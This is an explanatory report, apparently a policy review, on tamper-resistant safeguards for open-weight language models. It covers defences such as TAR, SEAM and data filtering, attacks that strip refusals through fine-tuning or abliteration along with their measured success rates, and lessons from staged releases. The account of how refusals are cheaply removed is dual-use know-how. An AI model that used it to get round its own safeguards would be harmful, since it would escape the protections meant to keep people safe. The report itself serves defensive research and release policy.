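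The choice of H mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose H to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. To suppress knowledge, they had more success with a penalty that falls as the attacked model becomes less certain and spreads its guesses about the next word more evenly. For refusals, they used a penalty that falls as the attacked model comes to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

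TAR treats the simulated attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. This avoids tracing how a small change in the original weights alters every step of the attack, which an exact calculation would require.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack that ran for 500 steps by default. The table shows the percentage of four-option questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%. The last column covers subjects unrelated to the hazard.

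| Hazardous subject | No defence | Best earlier method, after attack | TAR, after attack | Harmless subjects, without → with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In these tests, run by TAR's inventors, suppressing knowledge worked well but lowered scores on harmless subjects by an average of about 10.6 points. TAR protected refusals only slightly. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5 percent with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

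### Making harmful training ruin the model

A method called SEAM lets the attacker proceed but tries to make the result worthless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train a model so that the fine-tuning that would remove its refusals also destroys its general ability. The method relies on the angle between two gradients. Let a be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, which an attacker follows downhill, and b the gradient of its error on harmless ones. SEAM measures how closely they align:

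S(θ) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The product a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the gradients. S is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker's step changes the weights by −ηa, where η is a small step size, which changes the error on harmless text by roughly −η(a · b). If S is negative, so is a · b, and each step towards harmful answers raises the error on harmless text.

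The full training objective adds two more terms:

L(θ) = U(θ) + αP(θ) + βS(θ)

U is the negative of the error on harmful answers, so minimising U increases that error. The attacker then needs more steps, each of which does further damage. Wang and colleagues take a logarithm of this term so that it doesn't overwhelm the others. P is the model's error in producing refusals to harmful requests. Minimising P keeps the refusals in place and turned out to preserve general ability too. The numbers α and β, set to 1 and 0.01, balance the terms. Minimising S exactly would require calculating how each gradient responds to every weight, which is impractical with billions of weights, so SEAM estimates that response by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights.

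Before any attack, SEAM lowered a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 percent. In one experiment, the researchers built the defence with some categories of harmful request and attacked it with others. A moderately strong attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 78.5 percent and left its general ability intact. Under the same attack, the SEAM model's harmfulness score stayed at 1.5 percent. The strongest attack cut the SEAM model's general score to 26.6 percent, which is close to what guessing would score on some of the tests.

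The mildest attack in that experiment worked better, raising the SEAM model's harmfulness to 11.7 percent while leaving its general score at 49.7. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 percent while its general score stays above 30, so this attack narrowly succeeded by their definition. They also acknowledge that someone might design an attack that removes the model's refusals while protecting its general ability, and that they had not tested SEAM on very large models.

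### How the defences did when outsiders tested them

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the original tests of two defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful requests resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the defended model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples differently for each of five runs. In two of the settings, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as one with no defence, and chance alone could also break TAR.

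The figures that RepNoise's developers published fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so nobody had misreported anything. But an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, so the worst run matters more for security than the average. If a defence holds in four attempts out of five, someone who attacks it five times has a 67 percent chance of breaking it at least once.

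*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found the same instability in RepNoise, with harmfulness scores of 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 in three runs of one attack. BECON, the method that paper proposes, varied by less than two points under the same attack, so a defence doesn't have to be this erratic. But BECON gave no better protection on average, with a mean score of 33.4 compared with 32.7 for RepNoise.

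Qi and colleagues also got very different results by using other training software, slightly changing the attack's settings, or changing the format of the test questions. They stayed within the kinds of attack the developers had claimed to resist. They want AI developers to limit their claims the way safe ratings do. One such rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but the later version of their paper claims hundreds. Casper and colleagues also put the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps.

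*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, five of which had published defences. Tampering can make a model obedient but useless. One Qwen model's score on a general exam fell from 59 to 18 percent when the researchers maximised harmfulness and ignored everything else. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's exam score by at most 10 percent, and searched 40 variants of each attack for the worst case. They graded answers from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

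All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR reduced harm only slightly, lowering the worst-case score for its Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. It also cut the model's score on the general exam by more than half, from about 45 percent to about 18 percent, before anyone attacked it. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from ignoring the requested answer format.

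Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack. Against that attack, a carefully tuned version of one defence, Booster, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, though it still failed against the full-strength attack. Such defences might be worth having against accidents, since fine-tuning for a harmless purpose such as customer service can also weaken refusals, and a company doing this isn't trying to find the strongest attack.

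Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests. After the same kind of fine-tuning attack, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight version, and a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

### Cheap removal against TAR and SEAM

TAR and SEAM were both designed to counter fine-tuning, but abliteration doesn't require fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried abliteration on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model with each defence. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered before and after abliteration, on three standard sets of requests.

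| Set of requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM fails against abliteration because its trap damages the model when someone trains it on harmful answers, and abliteration involves no training. The SEAM model lost only 1.5 points on a general exam after abliteration.

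TAR did better, but probably not by as much as the table suggests. The figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack got an answer. Another table in the paper, which describes the same full search, gives TAR 77 percent on HarmBench instead of 33. In a separate experiment, TAR's rate on BeaverTails was 83 percent instead of 26. TAR still beat SEAM in each comparison, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The model defended with TAR was also less capable, scoring 47 percent on the general exam against 63 for SEAM and 68 for the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may just be lost ability.

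Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On the Llama model, this cut the success rate of abliteration from 99 to 65 percent but left that of fine-tuning at about 77 percent. Combining it with TAR brought the rates to 67 percent for abliteration and 43 percent for fine-tuning. The combination works better overall than either defence alone, but an attacker would still get answers to many requests.

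A perfect defence against abliteration would not be enough either, because an attacker could fine-tune the model instead, as people did in 2023, at a somewhat higher cost. In TamperBench's tests of nine attacks, one form of fine-tuning did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models, and other forms were nearly as effective. The nine attacks did not include abliteration, so the results can't be used to rank it against fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations at much lower cost.

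Kuo and colleagues expect any defence that relies on refusals to remain vulnerable as long as the harmful knowledge is still in the model. Training a model to refuse makes it less willing to share that knowledge but doesn't remove it, which is the main reason to try data filtering.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on data from which they had removed hazardous biology. Their filter worked in stages:

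1. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few of them to raise concern and passed without further checks.
3. A small AI classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents. It estimated how likely each was to contain hazardous material, and the filter removed those above a cutoff.

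The classifier needed 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, which would cost roughly $6,000 at $2 per chip per hour. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the list of terms, which was 8.42 percent of the main training data. This was simpler but removed more harmless biology text.

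O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested both on facts and techniques related to biological weapons, a harmless stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that didn't show the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss on subjects outside biology.

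O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million word fragments. This was the longest attack they could find in any comparable study. The models resisted it substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences that developers add after pre-training.

A test with harmless text suggests why. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous subjects. The two worked about equally well before any tampering. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles with nothing about weapons, the circuit-breaking models quickly recovered their hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models did not. Almost any disturbance could bring back knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden, while an attacker had to teach the filtered models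 what they had apparently never learned.

Two other results were less encouraging. An attack on the activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the harder version, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect it taught the models general tricks for choosing between options. They also added documents with false biology to the training data, hoping a misinformed model would resist even better than one that lacked the knowledge. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even false text made them more familiar with the subject.

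These results call for some caution, given TAR's history. The people who built the filter reported the 10,000-step figure, just as TAR's inventors reported its early figures. O'Brien and Casper also led the 2026 review that describes filtering as one of the more successful approaches, so the review is not independent confirmation. But they have published the models and the code, so others can try to break them.

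### When someone supplies the missing facts

A model can use a fact it doesn't know if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because circuit breaking also disrupts the model's handling of hazardous text in the prompt. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

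This matters less if the attacker has to find the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can give a model a search tool could also search for themselves, so the model would probably add little. That seems right for a simple fact but less convincing for a long project, where a novice may not know what to look for or how to combine the results. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field. The same may be true of models, in which case a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with full internet access. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

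When novices worked on biology problems at a computer, models didn't help them on a long problem for which they already had the key paper. This is some indirect evidence that filtering offers protection, because a filtered model would be worse at supplying the kind of information in that paper. But current models work as agents that can search, read and compare hundreds of documents, so the protection will shrink if a model's general research skill can make up for its ignorance of a subject.

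The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without hazardous biology and connect it to a database of the missing material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way, because anyone who has the weights can connect the model to anything. Filtering an open model therefore makes it less useful to legitimate biologists too, unless they supply the material themselves.

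### gpt-oss and the limits of filtering

Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one implementation ineffective on gpt-oss, in the misuse study OpenAI ran before releasing the model. The reason is hard to determine because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading companies that mentioned filtering, including OpenAI, had explained precisely what they filtered or how they judged the result.

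There are several possible explanations. OpenAI's filter may have missed too much hazardous text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than they needed to. The larger gpt-oss model also has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a larger model may learn more from the few hazardous documents that get past a filter, or work out missing facts from harmless ones. Finally, OpenAI's researchers let the altered model browse the web, which can make up for missing knowledge. A filter that misses too much is fairly easy to fix, but stricter filtering may not help much if large models can infer what was removed.

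In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues still listed as open problems whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. This uncertainty is the biggest gap in the case for making filtering a condition of release. The models that worry governments have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, so a result from a model with 6.9 billion is far from settling what would happen at that scale.

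Filtering training data also works better for some subjects than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can provide a durable safeguard when it removes an entire area of science or engineering, but not when it targets niche scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can limit abilities that overlap heavily with useful ones, and give hacking and computer security as the example. Programmers and attackers can use the same explanations of software flaws, which appear throughout the manuals, bug reports and code that a programming assistant needs. A filter strict enough to make a model bad at hacking would therefore probably make it bad at programming too. Hazardous biology is a smaller and more separate body of writing, and few customers would need it.

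Hacking also depends less on particular facts than biology does. A later model that is generally better at long tasks would overcome most of the failures of gpt-oss in OpenAI's cyberattack tests, and filtering documents about hacking out of its training data would not prevent that. A biologist's knowledge of which laboratory methods work is much harder to replace with persistence.

Filtering training data is most useful against biological weapons, where cheap refusal removal matters least. It does little about fraud and similar harms, which are the ones that cheap removal affects most. A model that can write a polite business letter can also write a scam, and no developer could remove the material it learned this from.

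### What ten thousand steps cost

Resistance to thousands of training steps is less impressive given how little such an attack costs. Casper and colleagues warn that an attack of this length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took much longer, about 17 hours on two chips, but would have cost roughly $70 at $2 per chip per hour. The attacker would also need suitable biology texts, and Casper and colleagues think it unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

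The filtered models resisted that attack, so restoring the knowledge costs more than about $70 for a model of this size, but the result doesn't show how much more. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the model's original training. Tamirisa and colleagues set an upper limit for attacks of this kind by excluding anyone who could spend a significant fraction of the pre-training cost, since such an attacker could build a model without safeguards instead. These tests did not cover the very wide range of budgets between $70 and that limit.

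Larger models would cost more to retrain. If the price rose in proportion to size, the same attack on a model 100 times larger would cost about $7,000. It would also take expertise, as Tse and colleagues note. The cost and the expertise required would discourage most individuals, but $7,000 is only about 1.6 times the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on removing the refusals from GLM-5.3. The attacker in OpenAI's study, with a budget of at least $1 million, could pay for the attack more than 140 times.

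Expertise may not remain an obstacle for long either. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post on these defences, argues that once an AI model can help an attacker with the engineering, tamper resistance largely comes down to raising the attacker's costs. It is reasonable to expect such help, because AI agents already do much of the engineering at leading AI companies. A defence that relies on being difficult to engineer around will probably lose value faster than one that forces the attacker to buy a lot of computing.

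Once one person publishes a retrained model, anyone can use it, so a developer who relies on filtering training data has to consider how much retraining the best-funded person willing to publish the result could afford. Filtering still has an advantage over refusal training, because removing refusals exposes whatever the model learned in training, in every subject at once, while retraining a filtered model restores only what the attacker's material covers.

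## Whether staged release works when the last stage cannot be undone

Since developers can't rely on a strong model's safeguards to survive tampering, some widen access in steps. They might start with a few testers, then offer a public service on their own servers, and finally let everyone download the weights. A developer can shut down the service but can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Staging helps only if developers find a reason in the earlier steps not to release the weights, or if those steps give other people time to prepare.

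### What the early stages can achieve

The American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* then explained the purpose of each stage of a release. Defenders get early access to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, for instance to build tools that detect attacks. Safety researchers can examine the model's internals. The public gets monitored access so the developer can see how people misuse the model before removing the controls. The company compares the early access to the software security custom of telling the maker about a flaw privately and allowing time to repair it.

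Monitoring real use works better for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hosted model has a million users and that one in 100,000 would attempt something catastrophic each year. In an 11-day trial, the developer should expect 0.3 attempts and has a 74 percent chance of seeing none, even if its monitoring catches every attempt. The developer would learn a great deal about spam but almost nothing about weapons. A careful attacker also has an obvious reason to avoid a monitored service if the developer has announced when it will release the weights.

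Time to prepare helps most where defences are quick to build. A few weeks can be enough to repair a serious software flaw, though not to install the repair everywhere. A few weeks make little difference to a biological threat if, as Amodei argues, a defence would take years.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

The best-known staged release is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a text generator. The company was worried about fake news, impersonation and automated spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion weights followed in May, August and November. Meanwhile, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave larger versions to a few research partners.

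In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated text from the largest version of GPT-2 as only slightly more credible than text from the next largest, 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale. A group at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and concluded that extremists could use it for propaganda. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest version's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

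This was a fairly good test. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so researchers studied the same model an attacker would get. The Middlebury work was an early form of malicious fine-tuning. Each version was also only two or three times the size of the one before, so experience with one was a reasonable guide to the next.

But OpenAI did not control access to GPT-2 for the full nine months of its staged release. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. By November, withholding OpenAI's copy would have protected very little. No one can tell whether the delay prevented misuse, because people might not have misused the model even if OpenAI had released it sooner.

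### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried to stop at a middle stage of release. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. On 3 March someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

Leaks of this kind are likely whenever many people hold the file. If a developer approves 200 researchers and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, through malice or carelessness, the chance of at least one leak is 87 percent. Better vetting reduces the chance that any one researcher leaks the weights, but admitting more researchers to make the programme more useful increases the overall risk.

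LLaMA is therefore evidence only against restricted access that hands over the weights. A researcher who uses a model on the developer's servers has no file to leak. Özcan and colleagues recommend letting credentialed researchers download some high-risk models, under rules like those of medical databases such as UK Biobank, and giving others a "sandbox" where they can experiment without direct access to the weights. The sandbox seems much safer for a model that would be dangerous in public. A developer who allows downloads should probably treat them as a full release, since the weights may be public within a week.

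### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available through its own apps and paid API on 16 July 2026. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the full weights by 27 July. The company was using the interval to settle technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers so that the rollout would be reliable. The announcement didn't make releasing the weights depend on any safety result.

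On 23 July the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment that placed K3's hacking ability between that of the best closed models and that of GLM-5.2. They said they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall estimate for K3 came from a single set of 41 tasks, while those for other models drew on several sets. AISI had already said that it would give K3 the same tests as other open models once the weights were public, so its fuller testing would come too late to affect the decision to release them.

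Eleven days is short for this work. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 was completed 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. But even a complete assessment of K3 would probably not have delayed the release, because nobody had committed to acting on it. Moonshot had named no result that would make it hold the weights back. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* points out that American regulators had no direct control over a Chinese company's release. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the White House did complain about K3 that week, alleging that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model by training on its output. That complaint is about property and has little to do with what K3 could help an attacker do.

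Moonshot also had commercial reasons to keep to its date. Scientific American reports that it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days of the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the customers it couldn't. Moonshot released them on schedule, along with a technical report that outsiders could have used during the trial (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already offering the model that day.

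An alarming result might still have changed Moonshot's mind, or the Chinese government's. The actual result was middling, which is when a decision rule written beforehand is most needed. The eleven days did give defenders a warning and some public test results, which is more than most open releases have provided.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Less than three weeks later, Z.ai delayed a release explicitly for safety. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such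 a delay (quoted from Reuters in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

Z.ai also listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan maintainers' code for more. This is a good use of a delay, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever people do to the model. The company also spent part of the two weeks strengthening the model's controls. That helped far less in the longer term, because altered copies appeared soon after the release.

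It is hard to judge how serious the two-week check was. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after safety evaluation with vetted partners. But the accompanying model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores for coding, hacking and office work but no results from safety or tampering tests. Without those results, or stated criteria for failure, outsiders can't tell whether the partners could have stopped the release.

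### What a trial on a server leaves out

A hosted trial covers a model with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place, and people who download the weights may face none of them. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared K3 on Moonshot's own service with the official weights on another company's servers. The first had an active filter and the second had none. (The model also reasoned before answering only in the first, so any difference in behaviour could have more than one cause.)

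Cheap removal of refusals makes a hosted trial a weaker guide to what happens after the weights are released, because anyone can soon choose a copy without refusals over the original. If the trial goes smoothly, the refusals may have worked, the monitoring may have deterred people, or the worst users may have been waiting for the download. The developer can't tell which, and in each case it has learned little about the altered copy.

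Reliable refusals make it harder for tests before release to show what an attacker could do with a model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, so the government testers saw roughly what an attacker would get. Had K3 refused reliably, it would have scored lower on the same tests and the report would have been more reassuring, but the model would have been just as dangerous once its refusals were removed. The testers avoided this problem with the American closed models by switching off their system-level safeguards for the tests. A developer of open weights could also give testers a version with its safeguards disabled before release.

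Hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain a model that stays on the company's servers, comes closer to the conditions after release. The company can see what customers do and cut them off. Casper and colleagues observe that developers who use this as a stage typically won't want to block harmful training data, because they want to observe realistic misuse. They are right that a trial without that data would teach little. But the company would then be letting customers build dangerous models on its servers, which seems defensible only if it vets those customers and watches them closely.

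### A stage that tests the altered model

A more useful stage would examine the model that attackers are going to have. Combining the methods of existing tests with published proposals gives a procedure like this:

1. Before testing, the developer writes down which attackers it has in mind, with their skills, money and time, and which results would stop the release.
2. It removes the refusals by several methods and checks that the altered model still works well.
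3. It trains the altered model further on hazardous subjects, with the budget of the strongest attacker on its list, and gives the model tools such as web search.
4. It compares the result with a fixed level of danger as well as with open models that people can already download.
5. Outside testers with full access to the weights try to do better.
6. The developer applies the rule from the first step and publishes the results.

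Zhang compares the first step to the plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which make it harder to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the data. The same reasoning applies to the stopping rule, because by the time results arrive, a company may have a public release date, partners with servers ready and customers it can't serve, as Moonshot did.

GLM-5.3 is a good argument for the third step. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. Z.ai says this ability developed faster than it expected. Someone who tested GLM-5.2 in June with only its refusals removed would have missed what further training could bring out by August. Few attackers have the computing power or expertise of a leading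 developer, so this gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical attacker could achieve. Still, a surprise this large is a reason to leave a wide margin.

The rule also has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer decides to withhold a model if its altered version can do 40 percent of some class of dangerous tasks. The developer tries 41 tasks and the model completes 13, or 32 percent. With so few tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 47 percent, so the true rate could be above the limit. Under a cautious rule, the developer would use the top of that range and withhold the weights until more tests had narrowed it. If the rule used only the 32 percent figure, developers would have an incentive to test less.

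Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of chip time, which is under a day and a half on 64 chips, the minimum that Moonshot recommends for running K3. Automated hacking tests of an altered K3 could probably have fitted into eleven days, especially if Moonshot had prepared the altered version before the launch. A laboratory trial with novices would have taken too long, since the one in 2025 lasted eight weeks. A developer seriously worried about biological risks has to start such a trial months earlier or accept a longer delay.

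### How many developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing its model under tampering, and none of the ten reports mentioned staged deployment. Casper and colleagues note that companies may have done things they didn't report, but outsiders have little evidence for judging a release they must take on trust.

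Thinking Machines has since published its own tampering test, in which it trained versions of both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking. The altered models gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Thinking Machines' attack appears weaker than OpenAI's, because the company does not describe training the models to be better at anything hazardous. Its conclusion also rests mainly on comparison with models already available, and that baseline rises as more capable models are released.

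Thinking Machines did not put Inkling through the public stages it recommends. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights were available at launch, while those of Inkling-Small were to follow after testing. The company defends this on the grounds that neither model was at the frontier, which is reasonable. But it admits that it has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or what should halt the process, and without those decisions staging only delays release.

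The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, asks for much of the procedure above. Tse and colleagues want testers to have full access to the weights and to try the whole range of alterations, including fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, compressing the model and merging it with others. They want developers to estimate in advance how much more dangerous a model will be without its safeguards. They also want developers to test again whenever the form of release changes, so a model that had passed as a hosted service would need new tests before its weights were released.

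The framework is vaguest about when to stop. It prescribes staged or restricted release for "yellow" models, whose risks are tolerable only with protective measures in place. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that many of those measures stop working once the weights are public. A yellow model should therefore never reach the last stage unless it has become "green", either because new evidence shows it is less dangerous than it seemed or because society's defences have improved. The framework leaves that decision to a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, its likely attackers, the conditions of its use and society's resilience. Such a judgment can cover more than a test score can, but it is also easier to skew to meet a launch date.

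They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, relying partly on Z.ai's account of its own conduct. The example would be stronger if Z.ai published what its partners found.

### Stopping short of a full release

A developer can make vetted access the final stage. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting software flaws, and have no plan to publish the weights afterwards. This lets the developer monitor use and withdraw access, but users don't get the privacy and independence that people want from open weights.

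Another option is to tie publication to the state of defences. A company might publish a model good at hacking only after maintainers had repaired the worst flaws it found, whether that took two weeks or six months. Thinking Machines similarly says that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes. But it has not worked out how to measure readiness, and a competitor may publish an equally strong model first. Open models already lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some of this time, but only if they can get a closed model to help them.

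Developers could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on a server, so that nobody can run it without them and they can watch for misuse and cut off access. Casper and colleagues describe two weaknesses. Attackers can rebuild the missing part or train a substitute from its outputs. This is easy when the part is small, and nobody knows how quickly it gets harder as the developer holds back more. The two parts also have to exchange messages for every fragment of text, which makes the model slow. Users would also depend on the developer's server, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to want the weights.

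Encryption doesn't yet offer a way round this. A developer could publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 is more than 28,000 times that size. Locking a model to approved chips would require special hardware that many users don't have.

Tse and colleagues mention a newer idea: confining chosen abilities to separate modules during pre-training and leaving those modules out of the published weights. As with data filtering, the published model would lack the hazardous knowledge even if an attacker removed its refusals, but the developer could still offer the complete model to vetted biologists on its servers. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

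## What the gain-of-function publication disputes teach

Biologists have argued since 2011 about whether to publish gain-of-function research that could help someone start a pandemic. These experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. People often confuse two comparisons between this dispute and open-weight models. Publishing a way to remove a model's refusals resembles publishing a way to alter a virus, while publishing the weights is closer to handing out the virus.

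### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The natural virus did not pass between people, but according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), it had killed over half of the few people who caught it. One virologist cited in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* thought that rate too high because the count missed mild cases. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison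 had obtained a similar result. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers and in December 2011 unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board did not think the benefits to science and public health, such as better vaccines or monitoring of wild birds, justified the risk of misuse. The board had no legal power over the journals. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* adds that withholding publicly funded results after submission because of the risk of misuse had no precedent. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* says that certain authorised researchers would still have received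 the full details under the plan.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, a pause that lasted a year. Both teams revised their papers, and at the end of March the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The board had seen additional data by then. It also argued that preparing for a pandemic takes global cooperation, which depends on sharing information freely, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Both papers came out that year.

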